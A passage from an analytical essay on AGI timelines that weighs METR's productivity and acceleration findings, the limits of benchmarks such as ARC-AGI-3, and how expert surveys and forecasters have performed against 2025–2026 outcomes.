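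The result was hard to reconcile with the time horizons METR had published a few months earlier. To investigate, METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt 18 tasks from the trial's projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. It often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own. METR noted that a program can't easily judge documentation, so benchmarks with automatic scoring may exaggerate how useful the models are in practice.

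The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and the slowdown it found no longer describes AI's effect on programmers well. METR's later trial, which reported results in February 2026, produced the uplift figures of 1.2 for programmers from the first trial and 1.04 for new recruits. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. Some programmers declined to take part, and some who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

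This selection works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. METR's trial lost tasks where AI would have especially helped, while OpenAI's records leave out tasks that nobody thought worth giving to an agent. The trials become harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. That is unfortunate, because the 2025 trial is the clearest evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own gains from AI.

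In its capability update of November 2026, METR tried to measure judgement more directly. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff graded the designs and found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are close to the part of AI research that OpenAI's staff say they still do better than AI, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Companies also can't easily automate rewards for this kind of work when training models. The failures therefore support Metz's complaint that benchmarks cover only a small part of what people do.

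But the models are improving at this work. Newsroom America reports that the best designs, from models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" by METR's standard, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these can show the direction of progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time, so nobody can say whether the step from borderline to good will take six months or six years. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Extrapolations of coding horizons leave this kind of work out. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the failures, but thought much more work was needed.

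### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to long extracts quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own estimates of its progress. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

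METR's two main claims were that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 comes from test scores, but the 80% is a judgement about causes, because nobody observed what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out one important alternative explanation. It acknowledged that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's share grew.

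The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks these models make the acceleration much clearer. He writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged.

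Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than the index shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that gain. Infobae says METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering the informal polls and an individual's speed-up doesn't translate directly into the company's.

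METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The programmers who felt faster while working more slowly illustrate this difficulty.

A twelvefold personal gain and a doubling of company progress could both be right. In Kwa's model, a twelvefold increase in effective labour makes progress 1.86 times as fast if α, the returns to labour, is 0.25, and about 3.5 times as fast if it is 0.5. The first result is close to a doubling, but it is weak evidence because α is a guess. The example does show why survey answers can't replace measurements of company progress.

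OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, and output is proportional to staff, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power. Answers about a hypothetical trade are still opinions, but the question is more revealing because it makes people weigh AI against something they value. It also produced a much smaller number than Anthropic's polls did.

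Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them rather than by working alone, which helps explain how large gains can coexist with short horizons. Naam's 16-minute horizon measures only what agents do without help, so it isn't evidence against this kind of acceleration. But METR's finding doesn't show that agents can take over whole research projects, as the most aggressive forecasts require. METR did see some signs that agents' independent contributions would soon become more important.

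Outsiders can't fully check any of this because Anthropic cut material from METR's original report of about 100 pages. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

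That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves readers relying on METR's judgement and independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and evidence of fast progress might attract investors. METR did disagree with the company's account, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

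### Whether more spending explains the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much AI contributed. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute because training compute is only one input. A company can also hire more researchers, buy more data, or use more computing power for experiments.

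OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, while its researchers were using coding agents more. But it cautions that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so the agents can't be credited with all the extra experiments.

Spending and AI assistance also overlap. At list prices, a median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An economist could count that money as a larger input to research, while METR would count the agents' work as AI speeding up research.

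The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If higher spending caused the acceleration, progress would slow again once budgets stopped growing so quickly. If AI caused it, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress could keep getting faster without a matching rise in spending. Suppose the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI is responsible for half of the acceleration instead of 80%. AI would then be speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. The lower figure is closer to what forecasters expected before METR's report.

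Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, but that advantage disappears once it catches up.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it was already near the frontier of AI capability and its researchers also use agents heavily. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index for the best models has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and even this difference may not be real because the two indexes use different benchmarks. OpenAI's pauses in July and August may have held its score down. Even so, if AI assistance alone could double a leading company's rate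 of progress, OpenAI's index should have risen much faster.

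## Whether high test scores show general intelligence

Capability indexes, including OpenAI's and Epoch AI's, summarise test scores. If the tests measure something other than general intelligence, the scores could rise for decades without indicating when AGI will arrive. Collecting more scores of the same kind can't settle whether the tests measure general intelligence.

### The first-step fallacy

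The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy. Researchers get a limited program working, assume it lies on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, and count every improvement as progress along that path. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus repeated his brother Stuart's comparison of this reasoning to counting the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards a moon landing. A chart of the monkey's height would show it getting closer to the moon, even though no tree is tall enough to reach it.

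The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which names four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. The first is the assumption that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Improving a chess program doesn't give it common sense, and Mitchell considered the lack of common sense the main obstacle to general intelligence.

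The comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that a rising measure need not lead to the goal, but it doesn't show whether AI is in that position. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, yet later liquid-fuelled rockets did reach the moon. Nobody could have predicted this from heights alone, without knowing why trees stop growing and rockets can go further. A critic of AI forecasts likewise has to identify something that current methods can't achieve, and a forecaster needs a reason to think they can achieve it.

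Mitchell's argument about narrow programs fits today's models less well, since a single model can write code, translate and do mathematics. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues instead that AI models can solve a problem and then fail a slight variation of it, whereas people who are good at one kind of problem are usually good at similar ones. That is partly why exams are useful for people, and a bar exam score may therefore reveal less about a model than about a law graduate. She describes research at Apple in which models did much worse on school arithmetic after the researchers added irrelevant details, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone had picked were small.

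This unevenness has limits. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's benchmark results into one number, which would work badly if results on different benchmarks were unrelated. But those benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, so the index can't show whether other abilities improve as scores rise.

### What critics think current methods lack

Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus has listed the same four missing abilities that an AGI should have: applying abstractions to new cases however little they resemble its training data, reasoning reliably with those abstractions, keeping track of individuals and their properties without inventing facts, and understanding complex sentences. In March 2025 he wrote that nobody had found a principled solution to any of these problems. He cited a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini failed at multiplying very long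 numbers, although the rule is the same for numbers of any length.

His 2022 Scientific American article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, illustrates his concern about unusual cases. A Tesla on autopilot drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver intervened. The software could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it failed to slow down for the combination.

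Marcus's argument would be weaker if models stayed accurate as problems became longer, stranger or more cluttered, without special training on such problems. A fair test would compare their error rates with people's on the same problems. Marcus accepts that people make arithmetic errors but thinks an AGI shouldn't, which is a stricter standard than a system needs to meet if it only has to match humans. He also gave AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving within two to three years, or by about March 2028.

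Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in a 2022 essay that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell, who quotes the essay, explains that people learn by acting on the world and seeking out information, while a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text.

LeCun's claim would be wrong if a system trained only on text could cope with unfamiliar physical situations as well as people do. But companies now also train models on images and by trial and error, and Brockman described speech, images and text as "all kind of one model", according to R&D World. LeCun could therefore be right about language and OpenAI could still reach AGI with a broader system. To rule that out, he would need to show that these additions are not enough either. His objection matters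 more for definitions of AGI that include physical work than for those limited to work at a computer.

Others argue that AI learns too slowly and stops learning once its training ends. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of its top players. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have practised for about 23 years, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. The contributor argued that AlphaStar might win a best-of-five match, but that over 100 games in a month the human would learn its habits and start to win. The contributor put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in 1,000.

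The factor of 2,500 applies to a system that knew only StarCraft. A model with broad knowledge might need much less practice at a new game, as people do. The contributor's example suggests a better test, which is whether an AI can keep improving at a job over months, against changing opponents or conditions, with about as much experience as a person needs.

The essay also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. If the proof is correct, that claim no longer holds, but the essay's argument about slow learning does not depend on it.

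### What ARC-AGI measures

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC test in 2019 to separate the ability to learn from skills that a system already has. Enough training data can produce high skill at almost any fixed task, so he wanted problems that nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

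For years, making models larger hardly raised their scores on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, while people scored above 95%, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are harder. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on them in 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the rules and the goal, and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it used the median number of actions among those who finished as the human standard. This standard is somewhat demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

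Efficiency strongly affects the score. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the formula for a level as:

score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the human standard scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model failed or that it succeeded with far more actions than the human standard.

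ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly scores changed after that. Its table seems to give the better score where the foundation tested a model in two ways.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
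| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8% | 100% |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games because ARC Prize used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes, so any other reasoning is lost between moves. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories instead of dropping them.

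Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided nobody developed them for the benchmark. That is a sensible rule. People playing the games also remember what they have just tried, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with humans, while the standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

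Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different test methods. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in about two months. With memory features switched on, it rose from 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test of Sol, to 99.9%. Both increases are very large.

### Whether a barrier fell

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even when AI could solve the games. That prediction failed within six months. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called this a "meaningful step change".

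The result also counts against parts of the critics' case. Astra's notes described each game in a compact code of its own, with objects, positions and rules. This looks like what Marcus thought was missing, the use of abstractions in new cases. Astra also learned unfamiliar games after its training had ended, with less experience of them than most successful human players needed. A system with fixed parameters can evidently learn a lot by keeping track of what has happened, though nobody has shown that this would work over months in a changing job.

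The scoring formula could make gradual progress look sudden, since halving the number of actions a model takes can quadruple its score. This effect probably explains only part of the jump. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

Others could reply that the test was narrower than the ability it was meant to measure. ARC Prize describes the games as "tightly bounded", with fixed rules and definite goals, and had said from the beginning that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its results support this view more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Missing memory features explain some of that gap, but even with them the model reached only 38.3%. Someone who had taken the ARC-AGI-2 score as a measure of general learning would have greatly overestimated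 the model's performance on the next test in the series.

Test scores can also be compared with performance in everyday work. In October, after Astra's release, agents at OpenAI still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra complained of odd questions and repeated steps on long tasks, and that its score on an index of coding agents had not improved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, wrote that the newer model "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". These complaints are weak evidence that ARC-AGI-3 is a poor measure, though, because the score could rise only from 99.95% to 100%, and a saturated test can't show whether a new model is better or worse.

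The 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* set out a common view of such tests, that failing one rules out AGI but passing one does not establish it. That is reasonable, but anyone who treats failure as evidence against general ability has to treat success as at least some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily a narrower system could pass.

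Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that Astra had a general, human-like ability to learn, and assumed that any system with that ability would pass. Astra's result should raise that estimate to 69% if a narrower system had a 5% chance of passing, but only to 18% if a narrower system had a 50% chance. The poor match between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores supports a chance closer to 50%.

AI systems did overcome a specific barrier, which was learning a closed, unfamiliar game from little experience. Chollet's claim that larger models alone would not achieve this has held up better. In 2024 developers turned to methods that let a system adapt while it works on a problem, and The Decoder credits those methods with the major progress on his tests. But Chollet had also complained that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field towards language models. *Quote of the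 day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recalled that remark a month after an OpenAI model had nearly mastered his newest test. A new idea was needed, but developers found it within a few years, and it built on the language models he had criticised.

### When a proxy stops predicting

Forecasters can answer that they don't need a perfect measure of intelligence. A barometer can be used to predict storms even though it only measures air pressure, and a benchmark could be used to predict AGI in the same way if it has predicted well so far.

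Time horizons have passed some tests of this kind, and forecasters have revised their forecasts when a prediction failed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that very fast progress might have produced 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was about two or three hours, so the paper substantially lowered its probability of AGI before 2029. METR's horizon estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, only half a year later.

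But this record mostly concerns how well past time horizons predict later ones. Meteorologists trust a falling barometer because they have seen thousands of storms follow one. No AGI has yet followed a rise in benchmark scores, so the scores can only be checked against nearer outcomes. At OpenAI, agents' performance on real tasks has nearly kept up with METR's trend at 50% success, but not at 80%.

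A test can also stop being a good proxy for general intelligence when companies try to raise their scores on it. Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark raises its score more than its ability on other tasks. In the crudest case, the model memorises the answers. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Hidden test questions, such as those ARC Prize uses for its official scores, prevent memorisation, but companies can still train their models on thousands of similar games.

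If such practice accounted for a third of the recent doublings on METR's chart, the underlying ability would double every 5.4 months instead of every 3.6. The step from a working week to a working year would then take 30 months instead of 20, ending in the spring of 2029. The published trend would look the same. To detect the difference, researchers need new kinds of tasks that developers have had no chance to prepare for. Each new ARC-AGI test partly serves this purpose. Scores collapsed when version 3 appeared, which suggests that earlier gains were partly specific to the older puzzles. They recovered within six months, whereas recovery on version 2 took more than a year. Faster recovery could mean that models have become better at learning in general, or that companies now work harder on each new test.

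A model can also score highly for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a system that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones often included a ruler. The score was correct for those photographs but would mislead a doctor about the system's accuracy on photographs without rulers.

The choice of tasks creates another problem. If models keep improving faster at work that software can check than at work that needs judgement, where METR still found them weak, benchmarks will become worse guides to how well models do work as a whole, even if no model is trained on the test questions.

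Programming tests are close to what an Automated Coder has to do, so they are a reasonable basis for forecasting one, but they are much further from OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but published no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

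## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their recent scores

Many people rely on expert judgement instead of benchmarks. AI researchers and skilled forecasters can take account of work that no test covers, though they may share blind spots. Nobody can check their dates for AGI yet, but many of their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have come due, and most of those about test scores and revenue were too low.

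### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. Katja Grace led all four rounds, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a threshold called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the wording in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar.

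AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. The questions were almost the same as in earlier rounds, so a change in the answers should mostly reflect a change in opinion or in who replied.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the sample in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace's team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

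| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In 2016 the surveys' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. It barely changed for six years, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. Sarma and colleagues mention a suspicion that forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever anyone asks. These surveys don't fit that pattern so far, because the forecast wait shrank from 45 years to 18. But the last two rounds fall inside the suspected range, so the next one will be a better test.

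The survey's date is probably later than the one AI researchers as a whole would give. Portfolio reports that the survey team expects its sample to underrepresent staff of the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the team found addresses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff were. Including more company staff would therefore probably produce an earlier date, though perhaps not a more accurate one, because they see unreleased models but also have money and reputations at stake.

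The answers are also old, so the 2042 date can't show how researchers reacted to the faster progress of the past two years.

### Why similar questions gave 2047 and 2116

The 69-year gap in the 2023 answers is puzzling, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every job. In the 2024 answers, the gap was 56 years. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the framing of the questions contribute. Perhaps "every task" sounds like an abstract list, whereas "all occupations" makes people look for the job that would be hardest to automate, but nobody has shown that respondents think this way.

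Curve fitting may widen the gap further. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years apart. Most of the 69-year difference appears at higher probabilities, where the method of analysis matters more. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

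An imaginary researcher gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50, but doesn't say when the chance reaches 50%. If the yearly risk is constant and the curve passes through the last answer, the median is 155 years away. A log-logistic curve, in which the yearly risk slowly falls, can pass through the first and last answers and puts the median 209 years away. Both curves come within two percentage points of all three answers. A median only two or three decades away depends less on the choice of curve, which is one reason to take 2047 more seriously than 2116.

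Question wording affects forecasts even when the definition is identical. The surveys ask some people for the probability by a given year and others for the year at which a given probability is reached. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings can move the date by 10 to 15 years. The change between the last two rounds was only five years, but AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same, so the change is still some evidence that opinion moved.

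### Doubts about current methods

Metz cited a different kind of survey as evidence against imminent AGI. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is strong evidence that many researchers doubt one route to AGI, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI to arrive. A respondent who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect that idea next year or next century.

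The news outlet Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones unlike those in its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 66% thought AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). Yet 52.4% of all respondents thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

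Those two groups are so large that at least 19 of the 103 researchers must belong to both, believing that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is at most five years away. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it is enough to show that the 76% can't be read as a prediction that AGI is far off.

What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. Since early 2025, companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning and given models better ways of remembering their work. If AGI emerges from language models combined with several such additions, both sides could claim that the survey proved them right.

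### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. In the April and May 2026 survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

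The "if" makes the median date earlier. A person who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 overall. Without the condition, their median date would be later than 2050.

Having the panel decide whether AGI exists avoids the need for a perfect test, but it can confuse readers. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute had to correct an earlier report. Experts had estimated that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario, but the report first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. The two can be very different, since someone could be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and that most will choose something slower.

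The median forecast for AGI is earlier on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Sarma and colleagues report that it moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus questions need verifiable criteria, so they describe a narrower target than most definitions of AGI do, and a narrower target is usually easier to reach.

| Group | Answers from | Target | Median |
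|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines could do all occupations | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
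| Metaculus | Early 2026 | The site's own checkable criteria | About 2033 |

HLMI is the harder target because it includes physical work, which the institute's definition excludes. Yet the institute's experts, who answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, gave a later date. Differences between the groups, or in how the questions prompted them to think about the future, evidently matter as much as the definition.

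Superforecasters have also changed their forecasts a great deal. In a 2022 tournament, before the release of ChatGPT, they gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2081. The definitions differ, so the 34-year change isn't exact, but it is much too large to be ordinary noise.

### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. It draws partly on the institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Annualised revenue is recent income scaled up to a full year.

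| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (panel medians) | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | About 4 hours in spring 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

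Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panelist's forecasts were even further off. He had forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, a level that models almost reached four years early. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which could have helped OpenAI's models. That access can't explain why the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were similarly far off.

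By the institute's own figures, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open, and its horizon of about four hours exceeded all three medians. Part of the error was therefore about a model that already existed, and many panelists had probably answered without knowing METR's result for it.

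The rest of the error came from their choice of trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in a little over eight months is about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which is METR's original rate from 2019 to 2025. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. Todd, who forecast six hours, explains his errors in a similar way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

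He also concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. But when asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, superforecasters gave the earliest median answer, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours Todd's conclusion. A high score in September can show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd forecast $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 and suspects that this is too optimistic. The misses on the two benchmarks are too large for the timing to matter, but the overall tally may look less one-sided in January.

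Todd's tally also covers only five formal forecasts, with three outcomes inside his intervals and two outside. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were unrelated. They are related, because one general speed-up in AI would raise all the outcomes together. There is good evidence that people underestimated progress in 2025 and 2026, but it is closer to one large surprise than to many separate ones.

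The largest forecasting error may turn out to be in mathematics. Todd reports that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and Todd expects validation could take years. If the proof holds, the median was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

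### Jobs and economic output

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none so far. In early 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

AI use grew somewhat faster than expected. Most forecasters thought people would do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. For 2030, the institute's experts expect 18% of American working hours to involve generative AI, while the public's median forecast is 10%, according to Portfolio.

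Record revenue is consistent with an unchanged economy. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. It could quadruple and still be hard to find in global statistics. Customers may gain more than they pay, but their gains would have to be many times larger than the revenue to show up clearly in GDP.

On these results, it was wrong to expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, but right to expect high scores to have little effect on the economy by 2026. A forecaster who defines AGI by economically valuable work has to explain that small effect as well as the high scores. Slow adoption could explain it, as could the difference between tests and real work, but the GDP figures can't distinguish between the two.

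### AI 2027's pace

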